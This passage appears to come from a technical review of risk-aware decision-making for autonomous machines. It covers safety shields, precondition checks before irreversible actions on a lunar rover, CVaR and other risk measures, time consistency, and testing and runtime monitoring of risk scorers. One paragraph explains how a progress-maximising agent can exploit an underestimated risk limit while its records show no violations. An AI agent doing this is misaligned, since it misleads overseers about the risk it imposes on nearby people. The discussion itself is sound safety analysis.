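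risk(s, a, h) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

where risk(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of an accident that the agent could achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. The shield permits an action if its risk is at or below a threshold. In some states every action is above it. The shield then permits only the least risky one, so it never leaves the agent without a move while an accident is still avoidable.

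The formula assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the current action, but it may not, and small risks accumulate. With a threshold of 0.01, the shield could allow all of 100 steps and still leave the agent with a 63% chance of an accident. The threshold for a single action therefore has to be far lower than the risk people would accept for the whole job.

Shields are usually very large tables of permitted actions, which don't show why an action is missing. Rieder and colleagues replace the table with small decision trees. Suppose a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle and the operator asks why it may not keep its speed. One tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. Another shows that only braking is safe below 5 metres. If the operator asks for more detail, the system explains that keeping speed would leave the vehicle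 2 metres from the obstacle after one step, and even braking would then end in a collision.

Engineers can use a conventional hazard analysis to build a shield or a similar controller. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) starts from a safety analysis of a factory cell where a robot arm and a person share a workbench beside a spot welder. One entry, for a person close to the active welder, has a severity of 5 and a 0.2 probability of injury if the controller doesn't detect the person or responds too late. Software turns such entries into a Markov decision process, and a model checker searches it for a controller that meets the safety requirements and performs best on criteria such as productivity. For this hazard, the controller has to switch off the welder, stop the arm, and resume work after a reset. Switching to a safer mode and back keeps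 the cell productive, whereas only blocking actions would not.

### Irreversible actions on the Moon

A limit can also apply to only some actions. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* for a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an unstaffed lunar base. A language model plans the rover's work, and the rover's inventory records may be wrong. Most mistakes only cause delays. If a spare part isn't on the shelf, the rover can look elsewhere. Two actions can't be undone: pulling a module out of a unit with the power on, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which locks in place.

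Each action has a list of preconditions, such as "the destination is empty" or "Earth has approved the removal". Huang and colleagues compared three rules for acting on preconditions the rover has not yet checked. They call an action hazardous if it is irreversible and at least one of its preconditions is false. In 21,000 trials per rule, a simpler program replaced the language model and the sensors made no errors. The times come from 27 runs per rule with the language model in a detailed physical simulation. Each time is relative to the fastest run on the same mission.

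| Rule | Before a reversible action | Before an irreversible action | Trials with a hazardous action | Median relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-replanner | verify every precondition | verify every precondition | 0% | 1.50 |
| FF-Replan | act unless one is known to be false | act unless one is known to be false | 7% | 1.13 |
| AKR (the new rule) | act unless one is known to be false | verify every precondition | 0% | 1.10 |

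Checking before irreversible actions removed all the hazardous ones. Checking before reversible actions as well made the rover slower without making it any safer.

In 58 full simulations under AKR, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an unchecked precondition 19 times during normal work, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The rover held back all 23. In 36 simulations under FF-Replan, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, 8 of which were hazardous. Six times it unloaded cargo onto an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up.

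Before an irreversible action, the rover usually only had to read one serial plate, which took 5.7 seconds. Sometimes the delay was much longer. On one delivery, the rover had already picked up the cargo when it needed to read the plate, so it had to put the cargo down first. The median time for that mission was 1,177 seconds, compared with 412 seconds under FF-Replan.

Huang and colleagues prove that, if measurements are accurate, AKR never takes an irreversible action on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the records are. In the full simulations, 0.72% of sensor readings were wrong. In further trials, AKR took no hazardous action at error rates up to 2%, but it took a hazardous action in 2 of 1,000 trials at 5% and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. The errors in those trials were independent, but dust or low sunlight could spoil several readings at once. The proof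 also assumes that people have listed every precondition and recognised every irreversible action, so a missing precondition undermines it just as a missing branch undermines a fault tree.

The rule suits dangers that a sensor can confirm or rule out. For example, a few seconds of looking will show whether a stand is occupied. But no scan can prove that a slope will hold an excavator, and toppling is irreversible, so under AKR the excavator would never leave level ground. For hazards like this, the agent needs an estimate of the probability of harm and a limit above zero on that probability.

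### How the methods compare

| Method | Source of the risk signal | Guarantee | Data needed | Explaining a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-tree scoring | trees drawn by people, with predicted probabilities | none on total risk | a transition model and severities | easy: hazards, cut sets and severities |
| Chance-constrained planning | probability of failure in the planner's model | a failure bound, if the model is right | a transition model | fairly easy: the branches that use up the bound |
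| Constrained learning | a cost signal during training | usually none for a trained network | up to hundreds of millions of trial steps, accidents included | hard: the reasons lie in a neural network |
| Learning with predicted accidents | a set of unsafe states | no unsafe action, under strict assumptions | experience to train the model | moderate: a predicted path to the accident |
| Shield | a model and a definition of safety | a risk threshold for each action, if the model is right | a model of the safety-relevant features | easy with small decision trees, otherwise hard |
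| AKR | preconditions and sensor checks | no irreversible action on a false precondition, if measurements are right | lists of preconditions and irreversible actions | easy: the precondition that is not yet verified |

Unlike the other methods, constrained reinforcement learning can discover dangers that no engineer thought to write down, provided they show up in the cost signal. But it discovers them by having accidents, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real excavator near people. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance would also be rare even in 500 million training steps, and the agent might forget it between occurrences.

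The other methods all need people to specify what counts as dangerous, and a fault tree is one good way to do that. Its top event can define the unsafe states for a shield, and the probability of that event can serve as the cost in a constrained decision process. This can give an agent both a firm limit on risk and the tree's readable explanations.

The limit applies to the estimated risk, however, and an agent that maximises progress tends to choose actions whose estimated risk is close to the limit. Gate arithmetic put the probability of toppling on the slope at 0.04, but the true figure was 0.092 because steep ground there was also rugged. A shield with a limit of 0.05 would let the excavator onto the slope if it used the estimate, but not if it used the true figure. If the slope is the quickest way across the site, the excavator using the estimate will take it every time, at almost twice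 the permitted risk, and its records will show no violations of the limit.

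## Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

A risk score is an average, so a frequent small loss and a rare disaster can get the same score. Suppose the excavator can take three routes across a site. On route A, it scrapes a fence one time in ten and loses 10 units. On route B, it crosses a gas pipe and has a one in a thousand chance of losing 1,000 units. Route C is a detour on which it always loses 1.2 units in fuel and wear. The expected losses are 1, 1 and 1.2, so an agent that minimises the average is indifferent between A and B and never takes C.

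Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives extra weight to the spread of possible outcomes or to the worst ones, but researchers have not settled on one measure. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk. Some papers equate it with randomness, others with error states, costs or constraints.

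### Three routes and six measures

In the formulas below, L is the loss from an action, written as a positive number, and α is a fraction such as 5%.

The worst-case measure is the largest loss that has any chance of occurring. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) object in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a car using this measure to plan its actions would never leave the garage.

Exponential utility is less extreme. Howard and Matheson studied it for Markov decision processes in 1972, as *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) notes. For losses, the measure is

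(1/β) × ln E[exp(βL)]

where E is the expected value and the positive number β sets how strongly the agent avoids large losses. The exponential function grows so fast that a large enough loss dominates the result even if it is rare.

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that the agent exceeds with probability at most α. To compute CVaR, the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, sort the outcomes from worst to best, add up probability times loss until the probabilities reach α, and divide by α:

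CVaR = (1/α) × [p₁L₁ + … + pₖ₋₁Lₖ₋₁ + (α − p₁ − … − pₖ₋₁)Lₖ]

The last term counts only the part of outcome k's probability that fits into the fraction. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for returns instead of losses. At a level of 5%, the worst cases on route B are the 0.1% in which the pipe breaks and 4.9% in which nothing happens. The CVaR is therefore (0.001 × 1,000 + 0.049 × 0) / 0.05 = 20. On route A, every case in the worst 5% is a loss of 10, so the CVaR is 10.

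The sixth measure is the execution risk from the discussion of long plans. Geibel and Wysotzki apply it in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* to error states, which are states that the builder has marked as unacceptable:

ρ(s) = P(the agent enters an error state at some time, starting from s)

In the table, a loss of 100 or more counts as an error, and the limit on the probability of an error is 0.0005. Among the routes within that limit, the agent picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

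| Measure | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | A or B |
| Probability of an error | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | A, since B is over the limit |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.01 | 1.05 | 314 | 1.2 | A |
| VaR, worst 5% | 10 | 0 | 1.2 | B |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10 | 20 | 1.2 | C |
| Worst case | 10 | 1,000 | 1.2 | C |

An agent that uses VaR goes onto the gas pipe because the disaster is too rare to reach the 5% cut-off. Even if the loss were a million units, the VaR of route B would still be zero. Majumdar and Pavone give this failure to account for the size of rare losses as a reason for robots to use CVaR instead. They also mention that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, changed its guidelines from VaR to CVaR in 2014. A limit on the probability of an error also ignores how bad the error is, but it does exclude route B.

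CVaR depends heavily on the chosen fraction. At any fraction of 10% or more, A and B have the same CVaR, because the worst cases then include every accident on both routes. An agent that uses the worst 20% would therefore be indifferent between the fence and the gas pipe, like one that uses the average. Above about 83%, C is no longer the best choice.

With exponential utility, the agent's choice can depend on the unit of harm. If the builder multiplies every loss by ten and leaves β at 0.01, the scores become 15.9 for A and 12 for C, so the agent switches from A to C although nothing on the site has changed. CVaR grows tenfold for every route, so the order stays the same.

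Some designers add a multiple of the variance to the average cost, which can produce plainly bad choices. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. Another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations, so its cost is never lower and sometimes higher. The average plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second. The first controller scores worse because its unusually good result increases its variance.

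### Using CVaR with fault trees

A fault-tree scorer can use CVaR if it keeps the outcomes separate until the last step. For each action, it lists the penalties of the possible next states with their probabilities. The ordinary risk score averages the whole list, while CVaR averages only the worst part.

The agent then needs the joint probabilities of the hazards. The earlier example had a collision with probability 0.05 and severity 100, and toppling with probability 0.10 and severity 40. The risk score was 9 however the two accidents were related, but the CVaR is not the same:

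| Relationship | Risk score | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 9 | 100 |
| Independent | 9 | 104 |
| Together as often as possible | 9 | 140 |

If the joint probabilities are too expensive to compute, the agent can fall back on an upper bound. The CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs, a property called subadditivity. The CVaR of a single hazard h is its severity multiplied by P(h)/α, or by 1 if P(h) is larger than α. Adding these gives

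CVaR ≤ Σ Sev(h) × min(1, P(h)/α)

Here the bound is 100 + 40 = 140, which is the true value when the accidents coincide as often as possible. Like the ordinary score, the formula requires only one probability per hazard and assumes that the severities add.

When every hazard is less likely than α, the bound is the ordinary risk score divided by α, so both rank the moves the same way. With α set to 5%, the shortcut doesn't help an agent whose hazards all have probabilities below 5%. The agent has to compute the joint outcomes or choose a much smaller α.

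Fault trees help most when the worst outcomes are very rare. An agent that simulates route B 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the pipe break, in which case it would estimate the CVaR as zero. A tree that combines the probability of digging too deep with the probability of a wrong map would give the 0.001 probability directly.

### Learning the whole spread of returns

An ordinary learning agent stores one number for each action, its expected return. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns, from which the agent can compute CVaR or any other risk measure. *Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels* (2026) describes three well-known designs. C51 fixes 51 possible values of the return and learns the probability of each. QR-DQN fixes evenly spaced fractions of cases and learns the return at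 each. FQF also learns which fractions to use.

Each design can miss a rare disaster or a small cost. Suppose an agent tracks 50 evenly spaced fractions, and the most extreme one marks the worst 1% of cases. The loss at that point on route B is zero, so the estimate leaves out the broken pipe. A grid of 51 values from 0 to 1,000 can include the disaster, but its points are 20 apart, so rounding to the nearest point turns the detour's cost of 1.2 into zero.

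Trinh and colleagues apply the idea to tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures. Their two planners keep a distribution of returns for every action. One sorts the simulated returns onto a fixed grid, and the other stores the values it has encountered, merging the closest pair when memory runs out. Each planner picks the next action to simulate by drawing a plausible distribution for each action, computing its CVaR, and adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

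The error in the planner's estimate at the start of the tree has a proven upper bound that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of simulations, so running four times as many simulations halves the bound. The fixed grid adds an error proportional to its spacing divided by the fraction α, which multiplies the effect of the spacing by 20 when α is 5%.

The tests used five small problems, including a maze with a guarded short cut and a road network where the faster routes carry a risk of a crash. Each offered a choice between a safe option with a modest reward and a risky one with a good average reward. Planners that stored only averages repeatedly took the risky option. The new planners did better in the worst cases and had fewer catastrophes, while the older ones remained competitive on average return. The problems were designed so that the option with the better average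 did worse in the worst cases, so the tests show that the method works where it is needed, but not how often a real machine faces such choices.

Learning a policy for CVaR directly is slow because the agent learns only from its worst runs. At a level of 5%, it ignores 19 runs out of 20, including all the successful ones. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) calls this problem "blindness to success", a phrase from earlier work. One remedy mixes the cautious policy with an ordinary one, but this helps mainly when the two policies would choose the same action in most states.

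CVaR normally applies to the total loss over a job. For a machine that runs indefinitely, *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead minimises the CVaR of the machine's losses once its behaviour has settled down. The method learns without a model and can converge to a policy that is best among similar ones, but only for problems with a finite number of states and actions.

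### Dangers that the reward does not show

All measures of the spread of returns miss dangers that don't change the return. Geibel and Wysotzki demonstrate this with a storage tank that feeds a chemical plant. The reward depends only on the outflow and is highest at 0.8, but the controller must also keep the tank's level between 0.25 and 0.75 while the inflow varies at random.

A controller that always chooses 0.8 gets a perfect return on every run, even if the level leaves its limits, so its returns have no spread and no bad tail. When Geibel and Wysotzki ran a method that adjusts its caution to the variability of returns, changing the amount of caution did not affect what it learned.

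Their own method learns the probability of an error separately from the reward. After each step from state s to s′, the agent adjusts its estimate for the action it took:

ρ(s, a) ← (1 − η) × ρ(s, a) + η × ρ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent would take next, η is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and ρ equals 1 in any error state. Over many runs, the estimated risk spreads backwards from the error states to the actions that led to them. The agent thus estimates the execution risk from experience, without a model. It first learns the policy with the least risk, which shows whether the limit is achievable, and then gradually increases the weight on reward until the risk reaches the limit.

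With a 10% limit on the chance of leaving the permitted range, the learned controller's total squared deviation from the ideal outflow was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for an earlier analytical method. Much of this gain came from the learned controller's ability to observe the tank's level and react to it, whereas the analytical method fixed the whole schedule in advance. When Geibel and Wysotzki also learned a fixed schedule, its deviation was 0.062, worse than the analytical method's.

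A builder could instead add a large penalty for overflow to the reward, so that CVaR would account for it. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the probability of an error would then be unknown in advance, and that it seems wrong to mix a plant's yield with the harm from an explosion that could kill people. A fault-tree scorer avoids the problem because it calculates hazards separately from progress on the task.

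### Engineered and learned risk

A fault tree can include an accident that has never happened. Engineers can draw the tree for a broken gas pipe before any excavator has hit one, so the agent can avoid the pipe on its first day. A learned estimate needs data, so if the agent's estimate for route B starts at zero, it stays there until the first pipe breaks.

But a learner can find causes that nobody listed. It could discover from a series of falls that an extended arm, which the toppling tree leaves out, is dangerous on a slope. It might also learn something false, such as that a corner of the site is dangerous, after two falls happen there by chance.

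An agent can learn about accidents in a simulator, where they do no harm. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example called CARL, which was trained in simulated settings and then moved to a new setting where accidents counted. CARL trains several neural networks to predict the next state and whether that state is catastrophic. In an unfamiliar setting, the networks' predictions differ, and the planner uses the range of results to judge how risky an action is.

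Zhang and colleagues tried two forms of caution. In one, the planner scores each sequence of actions by its predicted rewards in the worst half of cases, which is CVaR at a level of 50%. In the other, it takes the average reward and subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes. People had to define these catastrophes, such as a car touching the edge of the road.

The four test tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, running with a disabled joint, driving a car round a corner, and rolling two balls in a robotic hand. The test settings differed from those in training. For example, the cars were 0.05 to 0.1 units wide in training and up to 0.2 in testing. The results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

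The penalty for catastrophes worked best when the new setting was very different from training. It was the only method that got the widest car round the corner. On the running task, it reached a reward of about 1,400 with the fewest catastrophes, while the same kind of planner without caution reached nearly 1,200. The version that used the worst half of rewards reached only 750, and with the robotic hand it dropped the balls more often than the planner without caution. This is evidence for naming the hazards instead of relying on low rewards to reveal them, although the worst half is a much milder measure than the worst 5%.

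CARL's estimate of catastrophe is also cruder than a probability, because at each step it is the share of networks that predict a chance of catastrophe above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, ten networks that each predict a 10% chance would produce an estimate of zero. Averaging the networks' probabilities would give builders a better estimate to multiply by a severity.

A recent method learns from failures during training itself. Miao (2026), in *Learning From Failures*, presents Failure Episodic Memory Alert (FEMA), which stores the last steps of every run that ends in a fall or collision. At each later step, the robot's policy proposes several actions, usually five or ten. FEMA looks up stored failures that began in similar states and scores each proposal:

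score = distance from the remembered actions − λ × predicted risk

The robot takes the action with the highest score. A neural network predicts the risk, and the number λ sets how much it counts.

Miao combined FEMA with three standard learning algorithms on four simulated robots. FEMA improved sample efficiency, or how little experience an algorithm needs to reach a given performance, by an average of 33.11%, with gains ranging from 2% to 62%. Between 200,000 and 300,000 steps of training, a simulated humanoid using one of the algorithms with FEMA ran for an average of 829 steps per attempt, out of a maximum of 1,000, compared with 431 without FEMA.

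These figures measure how fast the robots learned and do not include accident rates. An average of 829 steps per attempt means about 120 attempts in every 100,000 steps, and some must have ended early. Miao also put a FEMA-trained policy on a real two-legged robot, which climbed a flight of 10-centimetre stairs in about seven seconds. The policy trained without FEMA did too badly in a second simulator to be tried on the real robot, so the two were not compared on hardware.

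FEMA's performance is sensitive to how similar a situation must be to a stored failure for that failure to count. On one simulated robot, the best threshold was 0.03. At 0.01 the memory was rarely relevant and early learning was slow, while at 0.50 the robot became too cautious and never reached the same performance. FEMA's risk value is only relative. The network learns it from how little reward remained before each failure, so a builder can't compare it with a 1% limit.

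A risk score can combine engineered and learned estimates by including a learned probability of an accident as one more hazard, next to those with fault trees. The learned estimate would partly cover Kaplan and Garrick's category "other", which is for accidents that nobody has thought of, but only where such accidents have already happened to the agent or in its simulator.

### Time consistency

An agent that minimises CVaR may reject its own plan halfway through. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with a level of 10%. Higher payoffs are better here, so the agent seeks the highest average payoff in the worst 10% of cases. It sets off on a route that yields a payoff of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a fork. At the fork, it can stop for a payoff of 0 or carry on, which yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

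At the start, the worst 10% of cases are those in which the agent reaches the fork. The average payoff in those cases is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 if the agent plans to carry on there and 0 if it plans to stop, so it sets off intending to carry on. Once it reaches the fork, carrying on scores −2, because that is the payoff in the worst 10% of the remaining cases. Stopping still scores 0, so the agent stops.

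A time-consistent risk measure rules out cases where an agent reverses its choice of plan even though nothing unexpected has happened and it is using the same rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the formal condition: if two plans cost the same now, and one is at most as risky as the other from the next step onwards whatever happens, then that plan must also be at most as risky now. Majumdar and Pavone show that CVaR can break this condition in another way. A plan's CVaR can exceed a limit at the start even though it would be within the same limit in every situation that could arise one step later.

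One fix is for the agent to commit to the way it judged risk at the start. To do this, it changes the fraction as events unfold, here from an initial 10% to 100% at the fork, where it compares plain averages and carries on. The required fractions are hard to work out in general, as *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes for financial trading. Commitment also makes the agent take more risk after bad luck. That is a strange property for an excavator that has slid towards a person, because the person gains nothing from the cases in which it would have stayed clear.

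The other fix is to nest one risk measure inside another. The agent computes the CVaR of the last step, treats the result as a fixed cost of the step before, computes the CVaR again, and repeats this back to the first step. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this form for robots but acknowledge that the resulting number is hard to interpret. Trinh and colleagues also plan with nested CVaR but evaluate the results with ordinary CVaR.

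Nesting can make an agent extremely cautious because it repeatedly singles out the worst cases among the worst cases. Gagne and Dayan extend their example with a chain of unlikely events that ends in a payoff of −5. The probability of reaching that payoff from the start is one in 10,000. But each event in the chain has a probability of 10%, so nesting carries the full −5 back through every stage. The agent therefore prefers a guaranteed payoff of −4 to starting at all.

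A second test by Gagne and Dayan compares the three rules on a grid above a lava pit, at a CVaR level of 18%. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling into the lava. Every move may knock the agent down one row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do this. The committed agent heads right from every square, even beside the lava. The agent that reapplies ordinary CVaR at each step starts to the right but turns back once it has slipped down a row. The nested agent heads left from the start.

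A committed agent also has to remember more than its present state, because the best action at the fork depends on how the agent got there. The usual solution is to add the running total of rewards to the state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) offers an exact version of this that gives the learner more frequent feedback, but it has so far been tested only on small problems. Another approach adds the current risk fraction to the state instead of the running total.

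In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) explain why the second approach can fail. The step-by-step calculation can overestimate how well a policy does in its worst cases, so an agent that picks the policy with the best estimate may choose the wrong one. They also prove that in some problems no single policy of this kind is best for every starting fraction. They advise training a separate policy for each level of caution, so a site manager who wanted to change the fraction from 10% to 5% would need a separately trained policy.

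The plain risk score avoids this problem because averages are time consistent. An excavator that plans again every 2.5 seconds won't abandon a plan just because time has passed, as long as it looks far enough ahead. Exponential utility is also consistent when the agent adds up its losses without discounting. A builder who wants to give disasters extra weight can still use the average, but first raise each severity to a power, such as the 1.2 in the earlier example. If each route is treated as a single step, the scores are 1.6 for A, 4.0 for B and 1.2 for C, which put the routes in the same order as CVaR at 5%.

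## Testing a risk scorer and monitoring it in use

Before relying on a risk scorer, a builder needs to answer four questions:

- Does each fault tree contain the right causes, joined by the right gates?
- Do the predicted probabilities match how often the events happen?
- Do the people at risk accept the severities?
- Does the agent choose better actions with the scorer than without it?

The fault tree and the predictions fed into it need separate tests. An excavator with a perfect fault tree for toppling can still drive onto a dangerous slope if its tilt predictions are five degrees too low.

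### Checking the tree, the severities and the choices

The builder can test a tree directly in a simulator with realistic physics. The builder generates many combinations of tilt, speed, rotation, ground and arm position, and looks for cases where the simulated machine topples although the tree evaluates to false. Runs with the arm stretched out downhill would soon show that the toppling tree leaves out the arm.

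*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) describes a way to find hazards that are missing entirely, by combining each option with what is true and what the machine believes. A robot near a possible blind corner can drive on, slow down, take another route or stop. The corner may or may not exist, and the robot may or may not believe it does, which makes 16 combinations to examine. The method treats stopping like any other option, since a driverless shuttle that brakes hard at a roundabout with no cyclist on it may be hit from behind. The excavator's builder can run every dangerous combination through the fault trees. If a combination makes no tree true, that points to a missing hazard or branch.

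Trials can't establish that a severity is right, so the builder has to ask people, including ground workers and passers-by as well as the manager who gains from faster work. As with the safety weight, it helps to ask about concrete trade-offs, such as whether they would accept a 2.5% chance of toppling to avoid a 1% chance of a collision. If people disagree, the builder can rerun recorded decisions with the highest and lowest severities they gave to see where the agent's choice changes, because the disagreement matters only in those cases.

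The builder tests the agent's choices by running it on the same simulated sites with and without the scorer and counting accidents in the simulator rather than using the agent's own estimates. The builder also has to measure progress, because an agent can avoid toppling by never moving. If the scorer cuts toppling from 2% of runs to 1%, the builder needs about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Good risk estimates don't guarantee good choices. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) describes this problem and uses a rubric to grade the tool calls that an agent actually carried out.

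### Why accident-free trials prove little

If an accident has probability p in each trial, the chance of no accident in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. A hundred safe trials are therefore consistent with an accident rate as high as 3%, and supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million safe trials. A single accident raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would need about 4.7 million trials.

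One in a million is also less strict than it sounds if it applies to each decision. At one decision every 2.5 seconds, the excavator would topple about once in 29 days of continuous work. The builder also can't count each decision as an independent trial, because decisions on the same slope share the same ground and map errors. Whole jobs on different sites are closer to independent.

Some safety targets are too strict to test directly in practice. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) sets a limit of one hazardous event in ten million flight hours. Testing that directly would take 30 million hours without such an event, or about 3,400 years for one drone. Any change to the software during that time could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

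### Testing what happens more often

The causes of an accident usually occur more often than the accident itself, so the builder can check their predicted probabilities against records. Suppose the agent predicted a 20% chance of rocking on each of 500 moves. The machine should rock on about 100 of them, and chance alone would rarely take the count outside 82 to 118. If the machine rocked 160 times, the prediction is too low.

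Checking each event's prediction separately is not enough when causes tend to occur together. In the example where steep ground is also rugged, the predictions for slope and rocking are each correct, but their product is only a quarter of the true probability that both occur. Over 500 moves, gate arithmetic predicts 10 cases of rocking above the smaller tilt limit, but about 40 would occur. The builder should therefore test the combinations in the cut sets as well as the single events.

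Near misses can provide data on the steps between normal operation and an accident. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2022) sort a robot's situations into levels by its distance from the nearest obstacle (more than 3 metres, 2 to 3 metres, and so on down to a crash). They count how often the robot moves from each level to every other and use these frequencies to calculate the probability of a crash.

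If each step's probability is estimated from how often it occurred in the data, a step that never occurred gets a probability of zero, so the last step in a chain needs extra testing. Suppose the robot comes within a metre of an obstacle in 10 of 10,000 runs and never crashes. The builder can then start 3,000 more runs from such close positions. If none ends in a crash, the upper bound for the last step is 0.001, and the bound for the whole chain is roughly 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. This takes 13,000 runs, whereas testing the whole chain directly would take three million. The bound is rough because ten close approaches are few, and the starting positions must have realistic speeds and directions.

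Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see whether the system copes. In the drone design, the hazard rate is approximately

rate of controller faults × (1 − share of faults the monitor catches) + failure rate of the monitor's hardware

If the controller fails once in 100,000 hours, the monitor must catch at least 99% of the faults to meet the target, even if its own hardware never fails. If the monitor caught all of 300 injected faults, that would support a catch rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. This holds only if the injected faults are like those that occur in service, but engineers tend to inject the faults they designed the monitor to catch.

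Randomising the faults helps a little. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varies the traffic, the moment a fault starts and whether the system partly recovers. One of its faults leaves each move safe but uses up the time the vehicle needs to finish its mission. A test that checks only for collisions would miss this fault. A useful fault to test on the excavator would be a tilt sensor that reads 3 degrees low.

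The builder can also simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correct for the difference. Suppose loose ground occurs on one move in 10,000, and the excavator topples on 1% of those moves. Three million ordinary simulations would produce about three accidents. Ten thousand simulations on loose ground would produce about 100, and dividing their 1% accident rate by 10,000 gives the overall rate of one in a million. But this method measures risk only in the conditions the builder chose. If the excavator also topples on firm ground once in 100,000 moves, the test misses most of the risk.

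### Which inputs are worth improving

A builder can't measure every input equally well, and an importance measure shows which ones matter. In the toppling example, the probability of the hazard is 0.02 + 0.18r, where 0.02 is the chance that the tilt exceeds the main limit and r is the chance of rocking on ground between the two tilt limits. At r = 0.4, the probability is 0.092. Halving r to 0.2 reduces it to 0.056, a cut of 39%. Keeping r at 0.4 and halving the chance of exceeding the main limit to 0.01 reduces it only to 0.086, if the moves that no longer exceed that limit fall between the two limits instead.

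The coefficient 0.18 is the Birnbaum importance of rocking, which is the hazard probability when rocking is certain minus the hazard probability when it is impossible. Multiplying each event's importance by the uncertainty in its probability shows where better data would help most. If r could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, the hazard probability could be wrong by 0.036. Exceeding the main limit has a higher importance, 0.6, but if its probability is uncertain by only 0.01, the effect is 0.006. Measuring how the machine rocks is therefore six times as useful as refining the estimate of extreme tilt.

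An input is also worth improving only if a better value could change a decision. If another route has a toppling probability of 0.06, the slope is safer only when r is below 0.22. For this choice, the builder needs only enough data to tell whether r is above or below 0.22.

### When a risk model is adequate

Eastwood and colleagues call a model adequate if it leads to decisions with an acceptable level of risk, and set three conditions. The model that tracks what the machine is doing must be acceptably accurate, because it switches the risk models on and off. The risk estimates must equal or overstate the real risk. The tracking and risk models must be consistent with the process model, which the planner uses to predict the results of its actions.

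The first condition is easy to overlook. If the excavator classifies itself as travelling after it has started to dig, the model for buried pipes stays off, no matter how accurate it is.

A scorer can use pessimistic estimates to enforce a fixed risk limit, because if an action's overestimated risk is within the limit, its true risk is too. To rank actions, the scorer needs estimates that are about equally pessimistic for all of them, since otherwise it could rank a riskier action as safer.

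Consistency means that the risk model and the process model assign the same probabilities to the same changes. If the planner accounts for the tracks slipping on wet clay but the risk model assumes full grip, the agent's risk scores will leave out the danger of slipping. But consistent models can share a mistake. In Cliff World, one version of the risk model copied its slip probabilities from the planner, so an error in those figures would have affected both.

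### Updating hazard rates while the machine works

Tests before use can't show whether rain has degraded the radar on a given day. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) recalculates the hazard rate during operation from sensor data and a bow-tie diagram. The diagram shows threats on the left, a top event in the middle and consequences on the right. Barriers along the paths between them may stop an accident from developing.

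In their main example, a simulated car meets pedestrians and other vehicles. A neural network should slow the car in time. If it doesn't, the top event occurs: the car approaches an obstacle too fast. Automatic emergency braking is then the last barrier before a collision. The rates follow from two multiplications:

rate of top event = Σ rate of threat × P(neural network fails to slow the car)

rate of collision = rate of top event × P(emergency braking fails)

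The failure probabilities change with the conditions. Emergency braking succeeds with probability 0.833 in dry weather or light rain and 0.056 in the heaviest rain, so the same number of fast approaches leads to more than five times as many collisions. If the radar fails, its probability of success is zero. The neural network's reliability depends on blur and blockage in three cameras, and on a monitor that detects unfamiliar images.

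Hartsell and colleagues estimated the network's reliability from 300 simulated scenes in which another vehicle was the only threat. For each condition, such as a blurred camera, they calculated the chance of failure as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of failures in n scenes. A barrier that never failed in 300 scenes would get a failure probability of 0.3% instead of zero. The calculation assumes that barriers fail independently once the conditions are known, so a shared cause that no sensor detects would make the estimate too low.

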